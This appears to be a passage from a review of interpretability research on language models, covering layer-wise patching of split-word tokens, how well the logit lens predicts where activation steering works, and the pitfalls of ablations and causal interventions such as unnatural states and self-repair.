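For words of two to six pieces, Busigin and Pinter patched the whole state at the last piece, one layer at a time. In the hardest case, where only the first piece differed, the patch closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words, Layer 5 for three-piece words and Layer 6 for six-piece words. The middle pieces help by passing information along. Corrupting the states at all the middle pieces together lowered canonicity by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

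The same two stages appeared in all 12 models tested, but at depths that varied with how the model encodes position. The six models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, reached the 80% mark between Layers 1 and 3. The five that learn a separate vector for each position, including two versions of GPT-2, reached it between Layers 5 and 10. BLOOM, which uses a third method, reached it at Layer 5.

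Busigin and Pinter suggest that direct access to distance lets a head pick out the previous token in one step, but they haven't tested this. Differences in tokenizer or training data can't explain why GPT-J reached 80% at Layer 1 and GPT-Neo at Layer 5, because the two models share both.

In GPT-2 Large and XL, patching the state after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. So the preferences that Kamoda and colleagues found in the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 are probably just the start of a longer process, though that model may differ from the larger ones.

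### Where the logit lens predicts steering

Steering means adding a direction to a hidden state to push the model toward an answer. In April 2026, Billa tested whether the logit lens can predict where steering works. For each layer, Billa took the average hidden state on prompts with a chosen answer and subtracted the average on other prompts. Adding this difference to the hidden states on the other prompts should make the chosen answer more likely.

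In Gemma-2-2B, steering from "London" toward "Paris" at layer 13, the middle of the network, had no effect. When the steering was applied at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". The logit lens ranked the right answer first for none of the prompts at layer 13 and for 20% at layer 22.

Billa then compared 24 pairs of answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", in five models. The best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. Part of this correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Accuracy and steering also both increase with depth, but in a separate analysis of five types of prompt, a correlation of 0.51 remained after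 Billa controlled for depth.

Trained probes were much worse than the logit lens at identifying the layers where steering works. They classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. For sequences such as days of the week, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by 0.4 percentage points, compared with 35 points at the logit lens's best layer.

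The tuned lens also chose worse layers than the logit lens for four of the five prompt types. The exception was geography, where the logit lens was most accurate at the final layer but steering there achieved only 0.1% of the best possible effect. Leaving out the final layer solved the problem.

The logit lens probably does well because it measures alignment with the rows of U, and steering raises a token's probability if the added direction lines up with that token's row. A good match between the lens and the steering results therefore shows where a state can directly affect the output, but not where the model first uses a word.

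Both studies tested Gemma-2-2B. Busigin and Pinter closed 80% of the gap in that model by patching states at Layer 2, long before Billa could find answers with the logit lens or change them by steering. The word that the model has just read can therefore affect later computation well before the answer is ready for output.

### What interventions can get wrong

An intervention can create a state that the model would never produce itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a model's natural states fill a disk of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disk. The paper also reports unnatural states after three common types of intervention on real models.

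This is harmless if the unnatural part doesn't affect later layers. It is more serious if that part activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, because the output can then change as the researcher predicted, but for a different reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what the researcher is claiming, and that unnatural states don't by themselves invalidate a result.

Busigin and Pinter's attention patch is relatively safe in this respect. Both words end in "or", so the patched state should be close to one that po + or produces naturally. But the patched state doesn't match the earlier position, which still contains "err" and which later layers can read. Setting a feed-forward output to zero is riskier, because ordinary text probably never produces that value. A less disruptive test would replace the output with the block's average output or its output for another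 word.

An ablation can also fail to show that a component matters, because another component may compensate for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer's output, another layer often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar but incomplete compensation after removing single attention heads in several models. If a head normally adds 1 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.6, the rest of the network has made up the remaining 0.4.

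Split words show a similar redundancy. In five-piece words, corrupting all the middle pieces together did 1.6 times as much damage as the total from corrupting each one separately. Testing one component at a time can therefore underestimate what a group does, so a small effect from one component is weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

The size of an effect also depends on how researchers measure it. The same attention patch closed 53% of the gap in canonicity, 42% in top next tokens and 60% in KL divergence. But it raised average canonicity only to 0.69, slightly above the average for the worst fifth of all splits, and in 72% of cases the model's top next token still differed from the one after the intact word, so these percentages don't mean that the patch rebuilt about half of the words.
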